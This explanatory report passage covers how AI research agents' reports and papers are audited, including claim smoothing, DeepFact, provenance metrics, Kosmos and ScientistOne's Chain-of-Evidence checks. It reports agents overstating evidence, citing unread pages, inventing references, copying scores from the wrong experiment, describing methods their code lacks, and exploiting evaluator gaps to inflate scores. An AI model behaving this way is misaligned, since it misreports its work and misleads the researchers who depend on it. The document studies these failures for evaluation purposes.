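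A conclusion in a long report can also overstate the evidence even when a cited passage supports it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". In one of their examples, a report concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than another. It cited a paper in which human raters preferred Emu3, which uses the favoured method, to its rival SDXL. But a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on a standard test. Checking only for a supporting passage would miss this conflicting result.

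To catch such cases, Singha Roy and colleagues have two agents search all the documents that a report cites, one for evidence that supports each main conclusion and the other for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as materially misleading. On the largest of four question sets, the share of misleading conclusions was 27 per cent for GPT Sol 5.6, 29 per cent for GPT Luna 5.6, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, about 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research.

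One likely cause is that agents cite pages they haven't read. Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 fetched only 2 per cent of its cited pages in full. A session log shows which pages an agent opened, so checking this doesn't require a judge. A reporting tool could mark each citation to an unopened page before anyone reads the report.

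Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the pages they had cited and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Misleading conclusions fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. Providing only the text or only the instructions had a much smaller effect. This result is compatible with the fall that Onweller and colleagues found, because an agent can use extra tool calls to collect more pages without reading any of them closely.

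The scores involve a good deal of judgement. Two people who scored the same 73 claims gave identical scores 58 per cent of the time. One of them agreed with the model judge on 62 per cent of the claims it rated misleading. The true rates may therefore be lower than the reported ones, although this affects the ranking of systems less if the judge is equally strict with all of them.

### Who checks the checker?

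These audits test their model judges against people, which assumes that people can do the task well. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *DeepFact*. They recruited PhD-level specialists and had each propose research questions in a field where they had published. Deep research agents wrote reports on the questions, and each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The specialists had to decide whether the wider literature supported each claim, which is a broader task than checking citations.

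Huang's team hid claims with known answers among the rest. They made the false ones by introducing realistic errors into sentences from the reports, such as reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. The specialists got only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims right, even though they knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who marked every claim unsupported would have scored 84 per cent. The specialists did worse, making 56 mistakes. If they judged each claim either supported or unsupported, they must have accepted at least 33 planted errors, because only 23 of the claims were true. Evidently, people who know the subject can miss false statements in a fluent report.

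Huang and colleagues concluded that a benchmark shouldn't treat its first set of expert labels as final. In their method, called Audit-then-Score, each claim has a verdict and a written rationale, and both can change:

1. A new checking agent, the challenger, gives its own verdict on each claim.
2. Where it disagrees with the benchmark, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor, who can be a specialist or another agent, compares the new rationale with the old one and accepts the change only if the new case is stronger.
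4. The accepted changes go into a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger receives its score against that version.

Suppose a specialist had marked "The fare rise caused the fall" as supported because the claim appeared in the newspaper article. A challenger might find the bridge's opening date and propose changing the verdict to "inconclusive". If the auditor agreed, the benchmark would store the new verdict and its reason, and later readers could see what had changed.

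After three rounds with progressively stronger challengers, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 to 90.9 per cent. They still used their own judgement. In one analysis of their decisions, they adopted a correct verdict from the agent on 22.4 per cent of the claims and kept their own correct verdict against a wrong one on 13.3 per cent. The agent misled them on 2.8 per cent. The later rounds took less work because only disagreements needed attention. The benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, about two-thirds of which went into the initial labels.

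The method can't correct an error that the benchmark and the challenger share, since only disagreement triggers an audit. In the same analysis, the specialist and the agent were both wrong on 11.2 per cent of the claims, and none of those verdicts improved. The labels could also drift towards the habits of the agents that challenge them. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever agents have changed more than 5 per cent of the verdicts.

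The paper's own checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, reached 83.4 per cent accuracy on the benchmark with GPT-4.1, compared with 58.5 per cent for the best of the older tools, which judge claims from short search extracts. It cost $1.16 per claim, or $116 for a report with a hundred claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3 per cent.

### A proposed standard for auditable reports

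The audits so far reconstruct the links between claims and evidence after the agent finishes. In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed that agents record these links as they work, and that developers measure the result. Under their Auditable Autonomous Research standard, a system is auditable if checking a claim takes far less effort than producing it. The checker may use only the report, the cited sources and a provenance graph, which links sources to claims through recorded reasoning steps. Each supporting link has a strength between 0 and 1.

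| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose support score is above a threshold ÷ all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses ÷ all such conflicts |
| Audit effort | Average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

The invented ferry report below has ten claims. A path counts as complete if the graph links a source to the claim through at least one recorded reasoning step. The threshold for support is 0.5, the value Rasheed and colleagues use in their example.

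| Claim | Citations and support scores | Complete path? |
|---|---|---|
| Fares rose in January. | Article 0.9, annual report 1.0 | Yes |
| The ferry carried 1.25 million passengers in the year before the rise. | Spreadsheet 0.9 | Yes |
| It carried 1.15 million in the year after. | Spreadsheet 0.9 | Yes |
| Passenger numbers fell by 8 per cent. | Spreadsheet 0.8 | Yes |
| The ferry lost 100,000 passengers. | Annual report 1.0 | No, the agent added the citation later and recorded no step |
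| The fare rise caused the fall. | Article 0.3, annual report 0.1 | Yes |
| A new bridge opened in March. | Annual report 1.0 | Yes |
| Most former passengers now drive. | Article 0.4 | Yes |
| Evening sailings are the quietest. | Spreadsheet 0.1 | Yes |
| Rival ferries kept their fares unchanged. | None | No |

Eight of the ten claims have a complete path, so coverage is 0.8. The report has eleven citations: two claims have two each, seven have one each, and one has none. Seven of the eleven citations score above 0.5, so soundness is 7/11, or about 0.64. Only five claims have both a complete path and a sound citation, which can't be determined from either measure. Developers could also raise soundness by having the agent drop weak citations without finding better evidence, so the two measures should be reported together.

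Contradiction transparency is harder to calculate because someone has to find every conflict in the sources first. If the article said that passenger numbers had fallen by a third and the report didn't mention this, the score would be 0/1. If the sources contained no conflicts, the score would be 0/0, and the proposal doesn't explain how to treat that case.

Rasheed and colleagues calculated coverage, soundness and contradiction transparency for two illustrative graphs about a single question. They did not score a working agent or time any experts. They let each field set its own support threshold, so scores from different fields may not be comparable.

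*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), from the AI company Domyn, is the nearest thing to a field trial. It describes a system that splits an agent's output into claims and searches for evidence for each one. The system found support for 87.4 per cent of 23,093 claims from a financial advice system and 69.6 per cent of 3,082 claims checked against Wikipedia. Domyn's own model judged whether the evidence supported each claim, and its judgments were not calibrated against people's. The evidence for the financial claims also included the agents' own logs, so one agent's mistake could count as support for another's claim. In the Wikipedia test, the search often failed to find a supporting passage, so some claims counted as unsupported may have had support that it missed.

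Audit effort needs the most caution of the four measures because it measures how long an expert takes, not whether the expert is right. The specialists in DeepFact accepted many planted errors, and a well-drawn graph might lead people to accept such errors faster. A fair trial of the standard would plant false claims in the reports and record both how many the reviewers caught and how long they took.

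## Kosmos: tracing scientific statements to code or literature

A research agent that analyses data has to link its statements to computations as well as to written sources. Edison Scientific released one such agent, Kosmos, in November 2025. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research question, and up to 12 hours later it returns reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code that produced the result.

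### From question to report

Kosmos works in cycles of up to ten parallel tasks. One kind of agent searches the scientific literature, and another writes and runs code on the dataset. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a shared, structured store of findings, which it uses to choose tasks for the next cycle. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) calls this store a world model. When the system judges the question answered, it writes up the main findings in three or four reports.

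An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, which together involve about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. That is far more than a language model can take in at once, so the agents share summaries through the store, which also links each finding to the task it came from. A summary can omit a qualification from the original analysis, so a careful reader has to follow the link to that analysis.

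The link for a computed result leads to a Jupyter notebook, a file that keeps code together with its output, and the link for a result from the literature leads to a publication.

### One statement and its notebook

In one test, Kosmos had to look for general principles in tables of neuron measurements from eight maps of nervous systems, covering five species. The tables gave each neuron's length, number of synapses (connections) and number of partner neurons.

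Kosmos reported that synapse count plotted against length "showed robust power-law scaling in seven of eight datasets". A power law has the form S = cL^b, where S is the number of synapses, L is the length, and c and b are constants. Taking logarithms gives log S = log c + b log L, a straight line with slope b. An analyst can therefore test for a power law by plotting log S against log L and checking how well a line fits.

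The statement is labeled `r9`, which identifies the analysis notebook behind it. There, a reader can look for the eight fitted lines, the dataset that failed, and the rule for deciding whether scaling was "robust". An earlier analysis, `r1`, influenced the claim by finding strong correlations between the same measurements and suggesting the power law, but the evidence for the claim is in `r9`.

The data came from a preprint that reports the scaling in all eight datasets. Mitchener and colleagues count Kosmos's result as a successful reproduction, which is fair for the general pattern. Without the notebook, nobody could tell whether Kosmos failed to find the scaling in the eighth dataset because of the data, the fitting method or a stricter threshold.

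### How Edison tested the statements

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They sorted the statements by whether they came from data analysis, literature, or an interpretation that combined findings. Expert scientists then marked each one as supported or refuted. When an expert answered "unsure", the team clarified the statement if it was badly worded and asked for a definite verdict.

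| Origin of the statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The paper gives only the percentages and the total of 102, but just one set of whole-number counts fits them. With 19 interpretations, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 36 to 77 per cent.

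The experts used a different test for each kind of statement. They checked a data analysis statement by writing their own analysis, which had to confirm the central idea but not the exact numbers. They checked a literature statement by searching for papers. For an interpretation, they assumed the findings behind it were correct and judged only whether it followed reasonably from them.

Edison didn't show the experts Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. This made the accuracy test more independent, because the experts couldn't simply accept Kosmos's working, but it also means the 79.4 per cent figure doesn't measure whether the links were correct. A true statement linked to the wrong notebook would have passed. The Kosmos paper doesn't report how often the cited notebook or paper supported its statement.

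### Repeating a computation and supporting an interpretation

One refuted statement came from a study of mice whose brains were protected by cooling. Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between a group of membrane fats and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. The expert found only a weak correlation that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3), and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. The expert caught the error by starting again from the data. Rerunning Kosmos's notebook would presumably repeat the mix-up, but the notebook would be the obvious place to look for the faulty line.

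An interpretation can fail even when every number is right. In the same study, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 per cent of one class of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0 per cent in mice kept warm. Kosmos suggested that this shift helped preserve the membranes in the cold. The expert accepted the measurements but rejected the conclusion, because the change was small, untreated mice fell in between, and other changes in the membrane might cancel it out. The report did not calculate how a difference of one percentage point would affect how well a membrane works.

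A statement that combines findings needs evidence for each finding and for the step that joins them. If a conclusion rests on two data analyses and the accuracy rates above apply independently, the chance that both analyses and the interpretation are correct is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579, or about 42 per cent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows why the 57.9 per cent rate may be too high, since the experts had to assume that the underlying findings were correct.

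The joining step is also the easiest to leave without evidence. In a study of scarring in heart muscle, Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant affects a protein called SOD2 by disrupting the site where a small RNA molecule, miR-222, attaches to the gene's message. The variant lies in the relevant region of the message, and a published experiment shows that miR-222 attaches somewhere in that region. But when Mitchener and colleagues checked databases of predicted attachment sites, they found none at the variant's position, so the proposed mechanism had no support even though both findings could have sound links.

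Repeated runs don't settle such questions either. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos found that a group of ten proteins declined faster after a certain stage. Edison gave its data analysis agent the same data and the claim, and five separate runs all confirmed it, which is good evidence that the computation is repeatable. The proposed interpretation was that the decline follows the build-up of tau, a protein that forms tangles in diseased neurons. But the samples came from people who had died, and software had arranged them in an estimated order of disease progression, so nobody had observed one change following the other.

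### The radiation-biology audit

Within weeks of Kosmos's release, two researchers outside Edison tested it on their own subject, radiation biology. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) rebuilt the analyses behind three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public data and compared the results with simple null models, which show what chance would produce. If Kosmos claimed that a particular gene predicted a response, they repeated the calculation with thousands of random genes and counted how many predicted it at least as well.

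| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random genes or gene sets that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts the response of p53, a protective protein | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | Failed |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Failed |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Held |
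| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613; hazard ratio 2.46 | 1.66% on concordance; 37.4% on hazard ratio | Ambiguous |

The OGT and CDO1 claims belonged to one hypothesis, so one of the three failed outright, one was half right and one was unclear.

Kosmos had no adequate evidence for its p53 claim, but Nusrat and Nusrat go too far in calling it false, because four cell lines are too few to refute it. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance 2 times in 24, or 8.3 per cent of the time. The auditors' significance threshold was 5 per cent, so even a perfect result would probably have missed it.

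The CDO1 result also calls for some caution. About 39 in every 10,000 random genes predicted the response as well as CDO1 did. That would be impressive for a gene chosen in advance, but Kosmos proposed CDO1 after analysing the same dataset. If it had searched thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it could have found several dozen that did as well. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that properly confirming the result requires new data or an experiment.

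The two measures give different results for the prostate cancer signature. The signature beat most random gene sets on concordance, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the score puts in the right order (guessing would give 0.5). Its hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk rises with each unit of the score, was unremarkable. But the hazard ratio depends on how widely the score varies between patients, and the study doesn't describe any adjustment for this. Concordance is therefore probably the better guide, and it suggests a real but modest signal. Many random gene sets can predict cancer outcomes to some extent because they reflect how fast cells are dividing.

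This audit was possible because Kosmos's output specified the datasets, the five damage genes, the twelve signature genes and the expected relationships, which let the auditors turn each claim into a test. They wrote their own code for the tests and added the comparison with random genes. They published Kosmos's prompts and reports but offer their own code only on request, so the audit is harder to trace than the work it examined.

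Linked code can also reveal steps that went wrong. In the heart study, one analysis, `r12`, failed because the data stored many very small probabilities as zero, some column names clashed and other information was missing. Kosmos didn't repair the analysis and moved on to a different method, which gave a clear result. A reviewer would want to know about the failed attempt before relying on that result.

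### Is a whole run auditable?

In the company's announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) describe the reports as "fully auditable at all times" and say that a user can trace each conclusion to the lines of code or passages that "inspired" it. The word "inspired" describes a source's influence on a conclusion, not whether the source supports it.

The size of a run is the larger difficulty. Edison estimates that a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do one of the analyses. At those rates, repeating an average run would take 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis, or about four months of full-time work.

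Checking only the claims that reach the reader is more manageable. A run typically produces three or four accounts of discoveries, each with about 25 claims based on eight or nine of the agents' tasks. At two hours a task, redoing the work behind one account would take up to 18 hours, and redoing all four would take up to 72. That is feasible for an important finding, but would cost far more than the $200 Edison initially charged for a run. At the measured accuracy, about five of the 25 claims in an account would be wrong, and the links don't show which ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic method could reliably judge whether a claim was accurate, new and important. Kosmos therefore lacked the kind of check before publication that ScientistOne later attempted.

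Checking every reported claim would still leave out most of the run, because the accounts draw on at most 36 of about 200 tasks. The other tasks matter because more analyses produce more chance findings. If each of the 166 data analyses tested one effect that didn't exist, a 5 per cent threshold would still give about eight significant results. A link from a claim to its notebook doesn't show how many other analyses Kosmos tried first. Rodriques and Hinks warn that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that longer runs are more prone to this. They also often run it several times on one question, and a single report wouldn't show the analyses from the other runs.

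People also choose which narrative a report presents. For the Alzheimer's study, Edison's team compared the reports from cycles 8 and 35 and preferred the earlier one. They wrote new titles and summaries from it, then had Kosmos generate a final report using the analyses from all 35 cycles. The paper discloses this, but a reader with only the final report and its notebooks might not know that people had made that choice.

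It is therefore reasonable to call a Kosmos report "fully auditable" in the sense that readers can access the evidence for individual claims, but the term is misleading if it suggests that checking a run is quick. Nobody has published how much effort it takes to audit each Kosmos claim, which would be the most useful number for a laboratory deciding how much of a report it can check.

### Changes during 2026

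In February 2026, Edison Scientific replaced its text-only literature agent with one that can also read figures, according to the company's *Agents* page. This matters for evidence links because many scientific results appear only in charts. The same page now lists the November 2025 system as "Kosmos Legacy".

*How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes the main change, a new version in May built around a persistent agent that writes code for whatever it needs to do. The old system sent tasks to specialised agents with hand-made tools and accepted no guidance during a run. Researchers can talk to the new one and give it feedback as it works, and it can start several helper agents that share files. It can also build a web page that presents its reasoning and results.

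Such a page is easier to read than a notebook, but it is only a work report, so an auditor still needs the session log. The record must now include any comments a researcher makes partway through, alongside the original request, because they may change the analysis. When several agents share files, the record must also show which version of each file each agent used.

Rodriques (2026), in *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, announced that the new Kosmos could work with a company's private data and that partners could train its underlying models on their own results. He again promised "fully auditable workflows". A drug company may be able to audit its own runs, but outsiders can't repeat an analysis without the data, and they would also need the same trained model to repeat the agent's choices. The 79.4 per cent figure is for the 2025 version, and neither May announcement gives a comparable figure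 for the new one.

A project from July is easier for outsiders to check. White, Skarlinski and Hinks (2026), in *Announcing Edison Advances*, report that research staff directed Kosmos in building a model that reads diagrams of molecules in patents. Edison Scientific released the code, datasets and trained models, and reports 93.8 per cent accuracy on a set of patent diagrams, counting a result as correct only if the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms is also right. Anyone with suitable hardware can test that figure without reading Kosmos's notebooks, but the released files may not show which decisions Kosmos made and which the staff made.

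## ScientistOne: recording evidence for every claim in a paper

Kosmos links its statements to evidence but leaves readers to check the links. ScientistOne, a research agent from Google Cloud, checks its own links before it releases a paper. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent and an audit that compares its papers with those of four other systems. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), a post on Google's research blog, uses a different name for the same system and describes it as an experimental prototype.

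### A rule with two halves

ScientistOne's design follows a rule that Google calls Chain-of-Evidence. Every claim in a paper must have a recorded chain of evidence (completeness), and that chain must support the claim (correctness). The ferry report's cited claim that the fare rise caused the fall would meet only the first requirement.

The rule covers four kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | Where the evidence must lead |
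|---|---|---|
| Citation | An earlier paper showed X | An existing work whose content fits the description |
| Number | The method scores 87.3 per cent | A recorded output, such as a line in an execution log |
| Method | The model has three layers | The code that implements it |
| Conclusion | The method beats the baseline by 5 per cent | Other supported claims, joined by reasoning that a reader can check |

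Meng and colleagues compare Chain-of-Evidence to ACID, four properties that a reliable database transaction must have, whatever software runs it. Chain-of-Evidence likewise sets requirements for a paper without prescribing how to build the agent, and it applies equally to papers by people.

### The three modules

The Problem Investigator supplies the references. It starts from two to four papers on the topic and follows their references and citations through Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. This yields 2,000 to 5,000 candidates, which a model narrows to about 500. Other agents read up to 100 of these in full and take notes. The finished paper can cite only works that the system retrieved, so each reference has a database record.

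The Discovery Engine searches for a solution to the research problem. In the standard setup, it explores five branches over five rounds. In each round, an agent produces up to four versions of a solution per branch, and an evaluator supplied with the task scores them. The system then keeps the two best branches and starts new ones from them. It stores the evaluator's raw outputs in a read-only record, so the writing agent shouldn't be able to change a score to suit its argument.

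The Paper Writer starts with an outline in which every factual claim has an evidence tag, a label pointing to a log line, score file, citation or other stored item. A program checks that each item exists and that the reported score matches the record. A model then looks for contradictions and overstatement, and another step repairs the outline. The system writes the paper only after these steps.

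Because the prose can drift from the outline, a Claim Verifier checks the draft again. It applies a different test to each kind of claim:

- A number must match the tagged log line, or a line within three lines of it, to within 5 per cent.
- A model must judge that the abstract of a cited work supports the sentence citing it.
- A description of the method must share enough wording with the tagged part of the experimental log.

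These tests are looser than the rule. A detail from the body of a paper often can't be confirmed from the abstract, even if the system read the whole paper. The test for methods compares two descriptions, while the rule requires a link to the code.

### Restating a claim that goes too far

Meng and colleagues give an example of a claim that contradicts its own paper: the text promised "sub-millisecond latency", but the results table showed 7.9 milliseconds. They don't print the repaired sentence. With an invented log line, the repair would look something like this:

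```
Draft:     The balancer runs with sub-millisecond latency.
           {source: "experimental_log.md:214"}
Line 214:  mean latency 7.9 ms
Restated:  The balancer runs in 7.9 ms on average.
```

The verifier follows the tag to line 214 and finds the mismatch. A model then rewrites the sentence to fit the log. Meng and Pfister write that such claims are restated "conservatively rather than removed", but they also describe removing claims that have no support or no source.

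Vague exaggeration is harder to catch, because a phrase such as "near-optimal" contains no number to compare with a log. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that some of these phrases got through. They suggest that this helps explain why an automatic reviewer gave three ScientistOne papers on the same task 1, 3 and 8 out of 10.

The last step deletes all the tags, so the finished paper has no more links than an ordinary one. To trace a number, an auditor needs the experimental log and, preferably, the tagged draft.

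The verifier used the tags to match 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1 per cent) in 15 papers to the log. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the checking software, which in one case treated the memory size of an "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. But a number that matches the log can still be the wrong one for the claim. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) mentions an audit in which most of the unsupported numbers in agent-written papers were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

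### Four checks on a finished paper

The Chain-of-Evidence audit needs only the paper, its code and its bibliography, so it works on papers from any system. It has four parts.

**Score verification** reruns the submitted code on the official evaluator and compares the result with the score in the paper. Some evaluators give slightly different scores each time, so the auditors run each one five times. They allow a difference of up to 1 per cent or three standard deviations divided by the mean, whichever is larger. With a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 20, the allowance would be 60/3,000, or 2 per cent.

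**Specification violation** covers code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting a gap in the evaluator. A language model checks the code five times, and the paper fails if at least three of those checks find a violation.

**Reference verification** looks up every bibliography entry in Semantic Scholar and three other sources. A model then compares each entry with the records found to catch entries that are only partly correct, such as a real identifier attached to an invented description.

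**Method-code alignment** checks whether the method section matches the code, again by majority vote among several runs of a model. The paper may leave out details, and it fails only if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

### The audit of 75 papers

Google's team compared ScientistOne with AI Scientist-v2 (the successor to Sakana AI's The AI Scientist), AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher. All five used the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems:

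- Prism: placing language models on a group of processors
- Cloudcast: sending data between clouds cheaply
- EPLB: spreading work evenly across the parts of a large model
- LLM-SQL: arranging tables so that a model can reuse earlier computation
- TXN: ordering database transactions so that they finish sooner

Scores on EPLB depend partly on hardware speed, so the team left EPLB papers out of score verification, leaving 12 papers per system.

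| System | Scores reproduced | Specification violations | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5/12 | 10/15 | 0/159 | 5/15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5/12 | 0/15 | 3/196 (1.5%) | 3/15 |
| DeepScientist | 11/12 | 0/15 | 42/201 (20.9%) | 5/15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9/12 | 1/15 | 21/222 (9.5%) | 12/15 |
| ScientistOne | 12/12 | 0/15 | 0/337 | 14/15 |

The result for references is the most convincing. DeepScientist was instructed to retrieve citations from databases, but it didn't use a retrieval tool in any of its 15 writing sessions, and about a fifth of its references were invented. AI Scientist-v2 fetches citation records before it writes, and like ScientistOne it invented no references. Building retrieval into the software therefore seems to work much better than asking an agent to do it. The figure of 337 is hard to reconcile with an appendix that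 gives ScientistOne an average of 55.3 bibliography entries per paper, or about 830 in all, of which the papers cite about 275.

Some of the wrong scores would be hard to spot by reading the papers. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported 1,538,006.69 on a task scored from 0 to 1. The number came from an internal measure, and the paper used it consistently. An AI Scientist-v2 paper reported 25.39 for a solution that scored 22.79, because the writing agent took the higher figure from another experiment.

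A paper can also report a roughly correct score but describe a method that its code doesn't use. Another AutoResearchClaw paper reported 3,311 on TXN, but the code scored 3,214 when rerun, just outside the allowance. The paper described a fast way of estimating costs, but the code ran the full simulation at every step. Excluding AI Scientist-v2, the auditors recorded 95 mismatches between method and code in 25 papers. In 49 of these mismatches, the code lacked part of the described method, and in 37 it used a different kind of algorithm. The other nine, all from AutoResearchClaw, involved undisclosed switches or code designed to inflate a score.

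ScientistOne's own failure was of this kind. One of its Cloudcast papers described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Meng and Pfister's post uses the same phrase as an example of what the baseline systems got wrong. The paper's appendix also reports this mistake for AI-Researcher, but the post doesn't mention that ScientistOne made it too.

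ScientistOne's lead over the best baseline is small on two of the checks. It got 12 out of 12 on scores, compared with 11 for DeepScientist, and 14 out of 15 on methods, compared with 12 for AI-Researcher. If the papers are treated as independent, a gap of two in 15 could easily be chance, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for even a perfect 12 out of 12 extends down to a true rate of 74 per cent.

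### Does the rule cost performance?

Meng and colleagues conclude that a system can keep evidence chains without getting worse at solving problems. The table shows the best score from three runs. AdaEvolve and EvoX search for algorithms but don't write papers.

| Task | Better score | Human expert | Best of the four baselines | Better of AdaEvolve and EvoX | ScientistOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
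| Prism | Higher | 21.89 | 26.26 | 26.26 | 26.26 |
| Cloudcast | Lower | 626.24 | 620.09 | 623.69 | 618.08 |
| EPLB | Higher | 0.1265 | 0.1449 | 0.1453 | 0.1459 |
| LLM-SQL | Higher | 0.6920 | 0.7320 | 0.7520 | 0.7222 |
| TXN | Higher | 2,724.8 | 4,311 | 4,310 | 3,906 |

ScientistOne beat the human expert on all five tasks and had the best score on Cloudcast and EPLB. On TXN it finished about 9 per cent behind AI-Researcher. The gap may be due more to its search budget than to its record-keeping. When the team doubled the number of versions allowed at each point in the search, the best TXN score rose from 3,636 to 4,348, though each figure comes from a single run.

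The paper does not compare ScientistOne with and without its evidence checks, so it does not directly test their effect. The systems also had different search limits. ScientistOne could score up to 100 versions in a run, while the baselines were limited to 20 solver iterations. The rule probably did little harm here, because most of the checking happens after the search for a solution has ended.

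The team also tried ScientistOne on five past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, where its scores would have earned two gold and two silver medals. But it could query the test scores up to 16 times, while the benchmark's official rules allow only one submission. On Parameter Golf, a contest to train a small language model where lower scores are better, it scored 1.0600; the leading score as of 27 April 2026 was 1.0611. These results show the search works on other problems, but the team didn't report an integrity audit of the papers.

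The extra computing may be a bigger drawback. Nguyen and Bagci's ScientistCrew uses 30 agents and checks every hand-off between them. On two tasks, it generated about ninety times as much text as a single agent, yet people found an average of 1.5 errors per paper in both systems' papers. Four papers are too few to rank the two approaches, but the results suggest that more checking doesn't automatically produce a better paper.

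### What the checks can miss

The same group built ScientistOne, designed the audit and adapted the rival systems to the tasks, and the adaptation affected some results. AI Scientist-v2 is designed to train machine-learning models, so the team rewrote its goals and changed how it chose its final solution. They didn't regenerate the papers after changing the selection method, so in all 15 runs the paper and the audited code came from different solutions. On the project's website, Meng and colleagues advise leaving this system out of comparisons on specification violations and method-code alignment. They still treat its score results as valid, but a mismatch between paper and code could affect those too. AutoResearchClaw writes programs in several files, and five of its 15 solutions failed when the auditors ran only the main file.

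The paper reports zero specification violations for ScientistOne, but it also describes one. In LLM-SQL, a solution may rearrange a table but must keep each value in its proper column. The evaluator counts rows and characters but doesn't check the columns, and one ScientistOne solution exploited this. According to a footnote, only one of the five judges objected, so the generated paper passed. A DeepScientist solution with the same trick passed with two objections, while an AI-Researcher solution failed.

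A majority vote makes this worse when each judge is likely to miss the problem. If each judge has an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing an exploit, at least three of the five will notice it only 32 per cent of the time. With a 20 per cent chance, that falls to 6 per cent. Human reviewers checked every violation that the audit reported, so the team could have sent them every paper that at least one judge objected to, which would have added only a handful of cases.

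Independent evidence suggests that the method-code check also misses problems. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real disagreements between papers and code from bug reports and reproduction studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also judges method-code alignment in Google's audit, found 46.7 per cent of them. Models had the most trouble with important steps that appear in the code but not in the paper. Unlike the audit, SciCoQA includes smaller disagreements and asks the model to list them without a hint. Still, the audit's result of 14 out of 15 is better read as "no large mismatch found" than as proof that the papers and code agree, especially as people reviewed only a sample of these verdicts.

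*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later improved the check by having some agents look for a paper's claims in the code and others look for the code's important steps in the paper. With GPT-5.4, this raised the share of SciCoQA disagreements found from 58.7 to 80.4 per cent, with slightly fewer false alarms and about 7 per cent more text processed.

All five tasks come with an automatic evaluator, so a score is easy to check. Meng and colleagues haven't tried the audit in biology or materials science, where the evidence may be a laboratory procedure that nobody can rerun from a file.

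### What an outsider can trace

The project's website offers 21 papers by ScientistOne with the code for their solutions. Outsiders can use these to repeat the score checks and compare the methods described in the papers with the code, but tracing a number to its origin also requires the logs, which research systems release less often than code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83 per cent had released code, but only 38 per cent had released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

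A claim with missing records can't be checked, but it isn't necessarily false. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) count uncheckable and false claims separately when they audit their own system, XCIENTIST, and three rivals. Across three research tasks, 14 of the rivals' combined 344 checks found a mismatch and 172 couldn't be decided. For XCIENTIST, 3 of 362 checks found a mismatch and 26 couldn't be decided. Better records mostly reduced the number of undecided cases. Google's audit doesn't make this distinction, so a solution that won't run because a file is missing can count against a system just as a false score does.

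### Citations and conclusions

Meng and colleagues' audit confirms that each reference exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Audits of deep research reports have found that working links often lead to pages without the cited facts. ScientistOne's verifier compares sentences with abstracts, but the paper doesn't report how often the final citations passed that test. The results in *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) are a reason for caution. Its system writes a paper only after validating an evidence chain for every claim it keeps, yet its measured claim support rate was 37.85 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the best rival.

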